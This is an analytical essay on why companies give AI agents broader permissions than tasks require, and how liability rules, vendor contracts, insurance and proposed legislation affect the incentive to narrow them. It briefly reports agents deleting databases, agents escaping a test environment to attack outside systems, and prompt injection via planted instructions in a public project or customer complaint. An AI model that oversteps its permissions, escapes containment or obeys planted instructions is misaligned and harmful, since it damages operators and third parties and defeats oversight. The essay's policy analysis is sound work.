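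But Crane did not know that the token could delete anything, so he would have put *d*, the reduction in risk from narrowing it, at zero. Making PocketOS liable for all its customers' losses would have given him no reason to change a token he thought was harmless, although it might have given him a reason to check what the token could do. Amazon made a similar mistake if, as it says, its engineer had more access than anyone expected.

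Replit began separating its databases within days of its incident, and Amazon added peer review after an outage that it called extremely limited, so neither company can have found tighter limits on agents too burdensome. Both had probably underestimated the risk, although they may have overreacted to bad publicity.

These cases can't show how often operators bear their own losses, because some losses are easier to notice than others. A company whose agent deletes its database finds out at once, and its founder may write about it. If a shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, neither the shop nor the customer may ever find out. Public accounts therefore probably overstate the share of losses that operators bear.

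Liability could matter more in OpenAI's case, because the break-in happened on somebody else's systems. LASST argues that OpenAI took risks whose consequences would fall on others. But OpenAI may instead have believed that its test environment was secure, and so made the same kind of mistake as Crane. The incident in Australia came a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI already knew by the time of the attack that its agents could get out, it had no good reason to assume there was no risk. Florida claims, according to WPTV, that OpenAI sometimes did not know what its agents had done. If the lawsuits force OpenAI to disclose its records, those may show how many of the 80 or so incidents it knew about by July.

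## Why do organisations grant more access than the task needs?

PocketOS and Amazon granted wide access even though they would bear much of the loss themselves, so operators must have reasons for it besides passing losses to other people. Some of these reasons raise *c*, the yearly cost of narrowing an agent's permissions. Others lead managers to underestimate *d*, the amount by which narrowing would reduce the yearly chance of a serious loss. Most of these reasons predate AI agents, and some of the best evidence comes from research on how companies manage employees' access.

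### Nobody can list the needs in advance

An operator has to write down what a task needs before it can grant only that access. Many companies start by bringing together technical staff, managers and users to chart all the access that everyone needs. Sinclair and Smith report in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that a senior security professional thought this approach ludicrous. The users did not have the time, and he believed that even if they had, they could not have recorded every detail of how the business really worked.

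Companies try to reduce the work by grouping permissions into *roles*, so that every desk manager, for example, gets the same set. Defining the roles can still be a huge job. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes field research at several large banks. A team at one retail bank had spent two years defining 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications. At another firm, a team estimated that there would be more roles than employees. Such lists also go out of date quickly. While an investment bank spent a few months reviewing its employees' permissions, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 changes to its organisational structure.

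The access an agent needs can change from one hour to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs only to read one project when its user asks for a summary of open issues. Her next request, to fix a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve a different project. A single set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them requires.

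Complaints to the shop vary in the same way. If the shop sorts them into 50 types, and its staff spend four hours on each type, at $100 an hour, listing the access the agent needs, the list costs $20,000. That is half of the $40,000 that narrowing access costs the shop in a year, and the staff will have to redo part of the list whenever the refund policy changes.

Some organisations don't attempt a list. Sinclair and Smith describe medical institutions that let every clinician see any patient's data, because working out who needs what is too complex and a wrong refusal could kill a patient. When *c* is that high, wide access can be the right choice even for an organisation that bears every loss.

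### Blocked work is easier to see than risk

When a missing permission delays a refund, the customer may complain the same day, and a clerk can trace the delay to its cause. An excess permission causes no complaints until somebody misuses it. A manager who restricts access therefore learns quickly about any delays this causes but may never learn what misuse it prevented.

According to Sinclair and colleagues, the investment bank's review cut most employees' active permissions by 30% to 50%, but it also removed access that many of them needed. Some employees had not recognised the description of a permission they used, and others had not known that one application depended on another. The benefit was much harder to measure. One employee pointed out that taking twice as many permissions from Alice as from Bob did not mean the bank had reduced her risk by twice as much.

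Narrowing access may also prevent less than an engineer expects, because people find ways around it. A contact in the oil industry told Sinclair and Smith about a refinery control room where somebody had written the password on the door so that anyone could get in during a fire. A medical practitioner broke her employer's policy by pasting images into PowerPoint and emailing them to an outside colleague for a second opinion. The chief information security officer of a large American corporation started each day by working out how to get around his own group's policies. These anecdotes don't show how common such workarounds are, partly because people who break the rules seldom want to be quoted.

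An employee whose agent keeps stopping for lack of access can easily run it under her own login instead. The organisation is then paying for a narrower account that gives it almost no protection.

### Agents inherit people's accounts

Copying a set of permissions takes much less work than designing one. Banks already did this with people. Sinclair and colleagues found that a new or transferred employee would often ask for a copy of the permissions of "the most well-endowed person in the department", and so received more access than the job required.

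Companies now do something similar with the many agents that work through a shared account or an employee's login. Oso, citing research by the security company CyberArk, reports that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to AI agents as to people. An agent can still have different permissions from a person under the same controls, but controls designed for an employee's whole job will do little to limit an agent to one ticket.

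An agent that runs under someone's account gets all of that person's permissions. At the banks, employees gained permissions as they changed jobs and rarely lost any. IT staff joked that they could trace a colleague's career from their permissions. If two employees at the shop start the refund agent on identical tickets, the one who used to work in accounts may give it the power to pay suppliers, while the one who joined last month does not.

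Sharing an account also makes it harder to narrow the agent's access later. The shop cannot remove the agent's power to pay suppliers without removing the employee's, and the employee may still help the accounts team at the end of each month. To separate the two, the shop has to create an account for the agent, which again means listing what the agent needs.

### The available permissions are too coarse

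Even when an operator knows what an agent needs, the software may not offer a permission that fits. Schneier compares this to giving someone a whole filing cabinet because that is easier than picking out the right files. In 2007 an employee of the British tax authority had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records from a database on the country's children. The employee copied the entire database, which covered 25 million people, because that was easier than selecting the sample, and posted it on discs that got lost.

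Business software often encourages the same shortcut. SecurityBuzz reports that companies manage more than 80% of access to online business applications through broad, fixed profiles, though it also gives that figure for Salesforce alone. A company that uses such a profile to give an agent one permission also gives it every other permission in the profile.

Finer permissions solve only part of the problem. GitHub offers tokens that allow a program only to read a single project. According to Parkinson and colleagues, such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private projects. But the user would need another token as soon as she asked the agent to write code. The more precisely a permission fits one task, the more often somebody has to replace it, and that work is also part of *c*.

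### The team that gains does not pay for the loss

A company may bear every loss while the team that decides on access bears almost none. When the shop bears every loss, narrowing the refund agent's access saves it $100,000 a year and costs it $40,000 in slower work, all of which falls on the support team. If the finance department charges the team only 5% of any loss, narrowing access saves the team just $5,000. The team will therefore resist a change that would leave the shop $60,000 better off.

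The security team may be unable to overrule that resistance. At the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied most closely, business groups did not have to adopt the technology department's projects. Technical staff held a "road show" around the bank to persuade these groups to accept new software for managing access, and some business units took little part in the permissions review. The bank's management left the security team alone as long as no breach occurred and nothing embarrassing appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. The bank had plenty of money for security and a strong concern for its reputation, so a company with less of either would probably have found the work harder.

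Teams may also put off removing unneeded access because other work is more urgent. SecurityBuzz writes that for decades companies treated cleaning up permissions as less important than shipping products. The study behind that article was delayed for the same reason. *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, from the permissions software company Oso, says its writer had wanted for years to measure how many permissions customers leave unused, but something else was always more urgent.

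### Removing access is nobody's job

People ask for access because they are waiting to use it, but few ask a company to take it away. In banks where employees reported to several managers at once, it was often unclear who owned a file or who should approve access to it. As a result, according to Sinclair and colleagues, the IT department gives people whatever they request and then cannot tell when they no longer need it.

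Their study is also probably the source of Johnson's estimate that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations have too much access. Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* presents that range as a finding about the employees of an investment bank, but the study's claim was narrower. People had told the researchers of cases in which 50% to 90% of those with access to a particular data store also had old access they no longer needed. These cases are good evidence that permissions accumulate, but they don't establish what share of a whole workforce has too many.

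In a more recent CloudEagle survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs, 48% admitted that former staff still had access, in some cases months after leaving, according to TechRadar. An employee's last day gives the company a date to close the account, but an agent may have no such date. The team that set it up can stop using it and leave its account open to an intruder. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) reports that companies are often unclear about who owns an agent, so it may take time to find someone who can approve a change.

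The danger from these permissions can grow without anyone making a new decision. A token that opened one small database last year may open ten now. If nobody has to review the token, the company will keep using last year's estimate of *d*.

### Why wide access was tolerable for employees

Permissions have always been only one of the restraints on employees. Zhao and Johnson's scheme lets employees *escalate* from a base level of access and relies on later audits and penalties to discourage misuse. Johnson told Tuck School of Business that the industry aspires to least access, but that "in reality it's broken everywhere". He and Zhao would not use escalation for a company's most sensitive information.

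The reasoning behind the penalty can be put in a simple form. An employee who cares only about money will not misuse her access if

*p* × *F* > *b*

where *p* is the chance that an audit catches her, *F* is what the penalty would cost her and *b* is what she would gain. Suppose a clerk could sell the shop's customer list for $1,000, an audit has a 10% chance of catching her, and losing her job would cost her $30,000. Her expected penalty is $3,000, so selling the list isn't worth it. The shop can give her wide access, avoid the delays of a narrower grant, and pay for only occasional audits.

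Dismissal is no threat to an AI agent, so *F* is zero. Parkinson and colleagues likewise argue that audits do not deter an agent, and conclude that the computer system has to enforce the agent's limits. The agent also has no use for $1,000. If it sends the customer list to a stranger, it probably misread its task or followed an instruction that somebody hid in a complaint, and a penalty would prevent neither.

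Some parts of the scheme still work for agents:

| Part of the scheme | With an employee | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base access | Covers her usual work | Covers its usual work |
| Escalation | She opens more data, knowing that she may have to justify it | It can ask for more, but the system must limit how much it gets |
| Audit | Deters misuse and detects it | Detects misuse but does not deter it |
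| Penalty | Makes misuse a bad bargain | Has no effect, though the company can correct or replace the agent |

Checking work afterwards is also less useful when the work happens faster. A clerk who wrongly refunds 20 orders an hour, at $60 each, costs the shop $6,000 in five hours. An agent that wrongly refunds 1,000 an hour costs it $300,000. In the survey that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, 58% of organisations said detection and response took five hours or longer.

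Employees' judgment and concern for their careers also matter. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that companies could tolerate giving people wide authority because it came with supervision, professional duties and risk to their careers. A company can build software versions of some of these safeguards. For example, it can require independent approval in place of separation of duties, and turn a written procedure into a rule that the system enforces. But it cannot give an agent a reputation to protect, or assume that the agent will recognise when an action that the rules allow would be a mistake. Spinellis similarly doubts that an agent will notice when a formally correct instruction makes no sense for the organisation. An agent told to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday might refund every one, which a clerk would be unlikely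 to do.

The shop could instead penalise the employee who set the agent's task. This would give her a reason to word the task carefully and check the results. It would do less to prevent harm from a method she could not have foreseen, and a severe penalty might discourage her from using the agent at all.

The threat of punishment does not always restrain people either. Spinellis recalls Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. One of its traders, Nick Leeson, effectively controlled both his trading and the back office that processed it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. He hid his losses until they destroyed the bank. The threat can even give someone who has already lost a lot of money a strong reason to hide the loss.

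Still, an operator that relies on its experience with employees will probably underestimate *d* for an agent. If the shop's clerks have had access to every order for ten years without a serious loss, the manager may conclude that the access is safe. But her evidence comes from people who worked slowly and worried about losing their jobs, and the agent does neither.

### Does competition force wider grants?

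Competition can increase *c*, the cost of narrowing access. If a rival's agent pays refunds within a minute and the shop takes a day, some customers will leave, and *c* includes the profit the shop loses.

A similar argument applies to society as a whole. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has warned that people are delegating more and more authority to machines, including drones, targeting algorithms and automated policing tools, and that this obscures who is accountable for the decisions. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with Joseph Walker, he said that institutions have always adapted to new technology after a delay, and that he expects a longer one with AI because it is developing so quickly. If rivals gain from delegating before the rules catch up, each has a reason to keep delegating, even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

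Fukuyama does not offer this as a precise forecast. He told Walker that he dislikes speculating about the future, and compared it to asking Thomas Edison to foresee the uses of electricity. His examples of delegation also come mostly from war and policing, where falling behind can have much worse consequences than a few lost customers.

That cost is easier to estimate for the shop. At 20,000 orders a month and $60 an order, it sells $14.4 million of goods a year. If it makes a 10% profit on them, losing 1% of its sales costs it $14,400. A shop that bears every loss gains $60,000 a year by narrowing the agent's access, so the wide grant is the better choice only if narrowing would lose it more than 4% of its sales. If the shop bears only 40% of its customers' losses, narrowing gains it $12,000, and losing less than 1% of its sales would outweigh that. The same rival therefore puts much more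 pressure on a shop that bears less of the loss.

Competing with a faster rival also justifies only the permissions that speed up the work. Customers notice if a refund takes a day to approve, but not whether the agent can edit other people's delivery addresses or whether its login still works at midnight. The users in Oso's study left 96% of their permissions unused for 90 days. Granting those permissions may have been easier than drawing up a shorter list, but they did not speed up any work in that time.

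Companies seem to be adopting AI faster than they can control it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that unsanctioned agents appear early in adoption, and CloudEagle's respondents said that the IT department did not oversee 60% of online applications and AI tools. Competition may be one cause, but an employee may also connect an agent without asking because it saves her an hour, whatever the company's rivals are doing. These figures are therefore weak evidence that competition leads companies to grant agents broader access.

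Customers can punish an organisation for giving an agent too much access only if they see the resulting failure, know who caused it and can take their business elsewhere. PocketOS's car-rental customers knew at once that it had failed, but people whose addresses leak may never learn where the leak came from.

Visible failures are also too rare to discourage a shop's rivals for long. If ten rivals grant wide access, and each independently has a 3% yearly chance of a serious loss, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will suffer such a loss in a given year. In most years, then, the shop's manager sees ten competitors working fast and none suffering a serious loss.

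### The manager's monthly target

The manager of the refund agent has a target of settling 95% of complaints within a day. The agent settles 97% with the wide grant but would settle 93% with the narrow one, because some complaints would wait for a clerk to open a second order. Her monthly report includes the percentage settled but no estimate of losses.

The manager of a shop's clerks cannot predict which orders a complaint will involve, so she has asked for her AI agent to have access to all of them. The agent runs under the login of a senior clerk who used to work in accounts. The order system has only one refund permission, which covers every order, and nobody has asked her whether the agent still needs it. Her clerks have had the same access for years without trouble, and a competitor has started to advertise instant refunds. She has no obvious reason to change anything, even if the shop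 would pay for every loss.

The wide grant has a 3% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss, an average of $12,500 a month. But the chance in any one month is only about one in 400, so she will probably see no such loss during her time in the job. The narrow grant would cut the average to about $4,200 a month. If the finance department put both averages in her report, she could see that narrowing the grant would save the shop about $8,300 a month and cost it about $3,300. But narrowing would also make her miss her target, so she would still have a reason to keep the wide grant unless the shop's owner judged her on losses as well as speed.

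## How do contracts and insurance divide the loss?

When customers win compensation from a shop whose agent harmed them, the shop can try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent or from an insurer. Whatever it recovers lowers *s*, its share of customers' losses, which gives it less reason to limit the agent's access.

### Following one loss along the chain

In the earlier example, an intruder who takes over the refund agent costs the shop $1 million in false refunds and its customers $4 million through stolen records. Suppose the customers can make the shop pay $1.6 million of that $4 million, so *s* is 0.4. The shop bought the agent from a software vendor for $24,000 a year, and the vendor built it on a large developer's model. Suppose also that the vendor was as much to blame as the shop, and would owe the shop $800,000 unless their contract specified otherwise.

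Most contracts between companies include terms on who bears a loss. A *liability cap* limits the total one company can owe the other, often to a year's fees. An *exclusion* removes liability for a whole type of loss, such as lost data. An *indemnity* is one company's promise to pay claims that third parties bring against the other.

| Contract between shop and vendor | Shop pays towards customers' losses | *s* | Yearly saving from narrowing |
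|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays its half, without limit | $800,000 | 0.2 | $36,000 |
| Vendor pays its half, up to a year's fees | $1,576,000 | 0.394 | $51,520 |
| Contract excludes this type of loss | $1,600,000 | 0.4 | $52,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the shop in full | $0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Exclusion, and the shop repays $400,000 that other customers win from the vendor | $2,000,000 | 0.5 | $60,000 |

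The last column applies the same rule as before and assumes that a wide grant raises the yearly chance of the attack by two percentage points. Narrowing the grant costs the shop $40,000, so the shop does it under a cap or an exclusion but keeps the wide grant if the vendor shares the loss equally or indemnifies it. The cap has almost the same effect as the exclusion because the $24,000 limit is small compared with what the vendor would otherwise owe.

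The vendor has good reason to insist on the cap. If it pays the developer $600,000 a year for all its shops together, and the developer's own cap is a year's fees, the vendor can recover at most $600,000, while ten shops with uncapped claims of $800,000 each would cost it $8 million. Some vendors now cap their buyers' liability too. According to the software company Linear's *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026), the caps in its contracts, which previously protected only Linear, now also protect its customers.

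### The large developers' terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, a business that buys access to Claude is responsible for all activity under its account and must judge whether Claude's outputs suit the purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". If the output is a refund, the business needs an approval step to check it before use. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost revenue and data, and caps what either side can owe at the fees for the previous 12 months.

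That cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic promises to defend a paying business against claims that the business's authorised use of Claude, or the outputs, violated someone's intellectual property. Subject to some exceptions, this would cover a photographer's claim that the agent copied her picture, but not a claim from a customer whose address the agent leaked. In return, the business must defend Anthropic against claims related to the business's inputs, which include whatever its users submit. If the intruder took over the refund agent through instructions hidden in a complaint, Anthropic could argue that the customers' claims related to an input. Whoever held the contract, probably the vendor, might then owe an uncapped sum, minus any part caused by Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

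Customers get less protection for products still in testing. For those, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity and cap its liability at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. These limits matter here because developers often release agents as trials first, as Anthropic did in 2024 with Claude's ability to operate a computer.

OpenAI's terms follow a similar pattern. Its *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for Enterprise customers to some claims about their use of outputs. Its services agreement makes a business liable for "all acts and omissions" of its affiliates when they use the service. According to an automatically generated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a business can recover at most what it paid over the past twelve months. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in which OpenAI disclaims liability for third-party services, which could include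 the order system that an agent works in.

Meta's terms contain the bluntest clause. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, warns that a major provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but does not name the provider. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the same phrase from Meta terms that took effect on 30 October 2026. These terms apply to any business that advertises on Meta's products, runs a Facebook page or uses WhatsApp Business, and a business accepts them by continuing to use those products.

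Meta also has separate terms for its Business Agents, which can answer customers on WhatsApp. According to National Law Review, these terms require a business to indemnify Meta for claims arising from the business's use of the agents, including lawyers' fees. If an agent misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop may have to compensate the customer and also pay for Meta's defence. Whether a court would enforce the indemnity depends on its wording, the claim and the applicable law.

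Meta's "solely responsible" clause covers AI features and the content they produce. Clauses that mention an agent's actions are more common in contracts with individual users. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* describes one such clause at Moltbook, a Meta-owned social network for AI agents. Anthropic also makes users of its consumer products responsible for "all Actions".

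These clauses determine which company ends up paying if a stranger sues the developer and wins. They don't stop her from suing, because she never agreed to them.

### Who gains a reason to narrow the agent's access?

No way of splitting the loss between the vendor and the shop gives both the full incentive to prevent it, because every dollar one pays is a dollar the other does not. This matters because each controls something the other cannot easily change. The shop decides what its agent can do, but only within the permissions the vendor offers, and many buyers never change the default.

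Suppose the vendor could spend $500,000 to make its agent open only the order on each ticket by default. The vendor serves 100 shops, and the change would cut each shop's yearly chance of the attack by two percentage points. If the vendor owed $800,000 per attack, the change would save it $1.6 million a year and pay for itself in about four months. With the cap, the vendor owes only $24,000 per attack, so the change would save it $48,000 a year and take more than ten years to pay for itself. The agent companies in Zhang and Xu's model underspend on safety for much the same reason.

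Even with the cap, the vendor has some reason to offer better permissions, since shops that bear the loss may pay for them. If the new default cut each shop's cost of narrowing permissions from $40,000 to $10,000, the 100 shops would together save up to $3 million a year, and the vendor could charge for some of that. But a shop will pay only if it understands what it is getting. PocketOS's founder did not know that his token could delete a database, so he would not have paid extra for one without that permission.

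An indemnity reverses the incentives. A vendor that must pay for every leaked record has good reason to ship narrow defaults, but the shop loses little by widening them to speed up refunds. The vendor can prevent this by making the indemnity lapse if the shop grants the agent more access than the default. A shop that widened access would then bear its $1.6 million share again, so it would have the same $52,000 incentive to keep the agent's access narrow as it would without an indemnity.

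Developers already attach such conditions to other promises. Microsoft, for example, offers to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products' output only if they use the products' built-in safety filters. Conditions can also require an approval step. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that since 12 November Anthropic's usage policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions affecting people's rights and wellbeing. A business that breaks that policy may have to indemnify Anthropic for resulting claims. A $60 refund is unlikely to count as high-impact, but refusing someone a loan might.

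### What insurance covers

The shop's existing insurance may not cover all the losses the agent causes. A general liability policy pays mainly for injury and property damage, so it might cover the customer who scalded her hand but probably not fraud following a data leak. The shop would need a cyber policy for that. Insurers wrote many of these policies with intruders and careless employees in mind, so they could dispute a claim when an agent sends out the records without anyone breaking in.

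Some insurers have avoided the argument by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. An exclusion gives the shop more reason to narrow the agent's access, but only if the shop knows about it. A manager who wrongly believes the agent is insured may leave its access wide and then have to pay the whole $1.6 million.

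Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies from Lloyd's of London insurers that pay when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy would be little use to a shop whose agent had been easy to take over from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents, which includes restrictions on the tools agents can call.

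Cyber insurers have long asked about access, including who has administrator accounts and how those people log in. Whether an insurer pays a claim can depend on the answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it required a second proof of identity from administrators, and the company soon agreed to the cancellation.

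Insurers could ask similar questions about an agent's permissions, and the new audits suggest that some do. It is harder to tell whether a company with narrower permissions pays lower premiums, because insurers seldom publish how they calculate them.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can make the shop less careful because the insurer pays for most of the harm, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a policy covers up to $2 million of the shop's liability to customers after the shop pays the first $100,000, the *deductible*. The insurer would pay $1.5 million after the attack. Narrowing the agent's access would then save the shop only $22,000 a year, mostly by preventing false refunds that the policy does not cover. Since narrowing costs $40,000, it would no longer be worthwhile.

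The insurer can restore the shop's incentive to narrow the agent's access by charging a lower premium for narrow access. It expects to pay $45,000 a year in claims if access is wide and $15,000 if it is narrow. If it takes that $30,000 difference off the premium, the shop saves a total of $52,000 by narrowing access, the same amount it would save without insurance.

A larger deductible also helps, but in this example it would have to reach $1 million before the shop broke even on narrowing. The policy would then pay only $600,000 of the $1.6 million, which removes much of the reason to buy it.

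Refusing to cover a shop that grants wide access is a stronger but harsh measure. If a clerk widens the agent's permissions for one busy afternoon, the shop could lose its cover and customers might not be compensated. The condition also requires the insurer to know what the agent can do. An annual questionnaire will miss permissions added after it is completed. Nearly half the companies in EMA's survey also had no automated central inventory of their agents to consult when answering one.

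Insurers have an advantage over the shops they insure because they see many more losses. An insurer covering 1,000 shops with wide grants would expect about 30 serious losses a year, and about 10 from 1,000 shops with narrow grants. If the losses were independent and the shops otherwise similar, the insurer could estimate *d* after a year or two and build it into the premium. A shop offered a $30,000 discount for narrowing its grant would then have a good idea of the risk without suffering a loss.

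### The AI LEAD Act

Legislators could also stop vendors and developers from using contracts to avoid the loss. The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving rights or unreasonably limiting liability for harm caused by an AI product, and would make such terms unenforceable. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so it would cover both the vendor of the refund agent and the company that developed the model.

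The bill would also let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. They could sue over unreasonably dangerous defects without proving carelessness. Unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive, the bill counts financial injury as harm. A claimant alleging defective design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A permission that opened one order at a time might qualify, which would give the vendor a strong reason to offer one.

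The U.S. Senate bill would do less to encourage shops to use it. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, and using a product as its developer intended would not count as either. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither. A shop that switched on wide access in the vendor's own settings could therefore be dismissed from the federal case. It might still face a negligence claim under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the shop could be held liable in its place and could then seek repayment from the developer.

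The word "unreasonably" would cause disputes. A $24,000 cap looks unreasonable beside a $1.6 million loss, but a judge might accept it if two large companies had agreed to it in exchange for a lower price. The ban also does not mention indemnities. A clause that makes the shop repay the vendor leaves the vendor liable to the injured customer, so the vendor could argue that the clause does not limit anyone's liability.

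Vendors would probably pass on the cost. When an agent has wide access, the vendor's uncapped half of the loss averages $24,000 a year per shop, enough to double the agent's price. The higher price might fairly reflect the risk, but careful shops would subsidize careless ones unless the vendor charged more for wider permissions. A small vendor might stop selling agents.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill may conflict with President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. In November 2026 Dickinson Wright wrote that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents, though senators had also proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act.

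### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A government could require companies to have enough insurance before they run or sell agents. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October discussed such a requirement for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear power. Under that law, the owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion.

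The shared pool gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI developers might have given OpenAI's rivals a financial interest in whether its test environment was secure. But Price-Anderson also limits the owners' liability to the insurance and the pool, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about larger losses. An AI version with the same limit would reduce *s* for the largest losses, where caution matters most.

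According to Keith, the experts at the event also said that AI changes so quickly that insurers would struggle to set a price, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A shared weakness could ruin an insurer that had priced each policy correctly on its own. If a single hidden instruction worked on the agents of 1,000 insured shops, an insurer expecting 30 claims in a year could receive 1,000 at once and, at $1.5 million per claim, owe $1.5 billion.

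Nuclear regulators also have fewer than 100 American power reactors to license and inspect, whereas an employee can connect an agent to an order system in an afternoon. A requirement of this kind would be much easier to enforce against a few large developers than against every shop that uses an agent. For shops, it would also bring back moral hazard, unless insurers could check what each agent is permitted to do and set premiums accordingly.

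A *bond* is money that a company sets aside, or that a guarantor promises, to pay claims against the company. A cash bond avoids moral hazard because the shop's own money is at risk, but it is expensive. If the shop could otherwise earn 8% on the money, a $1.6 million bond would cost it $128,000 a year, compared with an expected liability to customers of $48,000 if the agent has wide access. A guarantor's bond would cost less. The guarantor pays the customers and then recovers the money from the shop, so the shop still has a reason to narrow the agent's access. But guarantors prefer companies that can repay them, so the shops least able to compensate their customers would also find it hardest to get a bond.

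## When does liability fail to narrow permissions, and what would strengthen it?

Even if no contract or insurer takes over the loss, a shop may pay for little of the harm its agent does. It may persuade a court that it took reasonable care, or it may have too little money to pay. Its victims may be unable to prove their case, or each may lose too little to bother suing. These failures need different remedies, each with drawbacks.

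### What negligence leaves out

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared the incentives that the two rules create. One of his examples is a motorist who might hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, a motorist who drives carefully does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so she ignores them when she decides how far to drive. She may take a trip that is worth less to her than the risk it imposes on pedestrians. Under strict liability, she pays for every accident, so she drives carefully and makes only the trips that justify the risk. In Shavell's terms, negligence controls her *level of care* but not her *level of activity*.

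Courts could in theory treat driving too much as careless. Shavell thinks they avoid this because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, and they rarely know enough to do so. He adds that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard of care. So the breadth of an agent's permissions counts as a matter of care only if a court can judge how broad they should be.

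A court can sometimes judge whether a shop gave its refund agent too much authority. If the vendor offers a setting that limits the agent to the order on the ticket, the court can check whether the shop used it. Judging whether the agent needed a customer's past orders is harder, because the court would have to know how many false claims those orders help to catch. A court is very unlikely to tell the shop how many complaints it should leave to clerks rather than the agent.

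Suppose, as before, that an attack would cost the shop $1 million and its customers $4 million. Narrowing access costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 3% to 1%. The table shows the shop's expected yearly cost, including the cost of narrowing, if careless shops must pay for all their customers' losses and this shop has tested its agent properly.

| Legal rule | Cost with wide access | Cost with narrow access | Shop's choice |
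|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $150,000 | $90,000 | Narrow |
| Negligence, and the court examines permissions | $150,000 | $50,000 | Narrow |
| Negligence, and the court examines only testing | $30,000 | $50,000 | Wide |

If the court examines permissions, negligence gives the shop a larger incentive to narrow access than strict liability does, because narrowing access frees the shop from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes a loss less likely. The incentives are equal if a careless shop has to pay only for losses that narrow access would have prevented. Wide access then costs the shop $110,000, and narrowing it saves $60,000 under either rule. If the court examines only testing, the shop tests its agent and leaves access wide.

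Even a shop with narrow access may use agents too much. Suppose it could have a second agent, with equally narrow access, handle complaints for a sister shop of the same size. This would save $25,000 a year in wages after running costs. With a 1% yearly chance of the same attack, the company would expect to lose $10,000 a year and its customers $40,000. Under negligence, the company would gain $15,000 a year, so it would use the agent. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for its customers' losses and would lose $25,000 a year, so it would keep the clerks.

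One remedy is to apply strict liability to agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. As more shops use refund agents, for example, the total harm the agents can do grows, but the case for strict liability under the courts' test gets weaker because the agents are more common.

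Strict liability could also make a shop too cautious, for example by leading it to withhold quick refunds that benefit customers. It may make victims less careful too, although courts can reduce that problem by refusing to compensate careless victims. Shavell proved that if both sides can affect the risk of an accident between strangers, no liability rule based on their care and the harm gives both the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger when the injurer's choices matter more than the victim's. This is probably true of an agent's access, which customers can't see or change.

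### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how a firm behaves when it is *judgment proof*, meaning that it cannot pay the full amount it owes. A firm with $500,000 in assets loses the same $500,000 whether a court orders it to pay that sum or $4 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could never pay.

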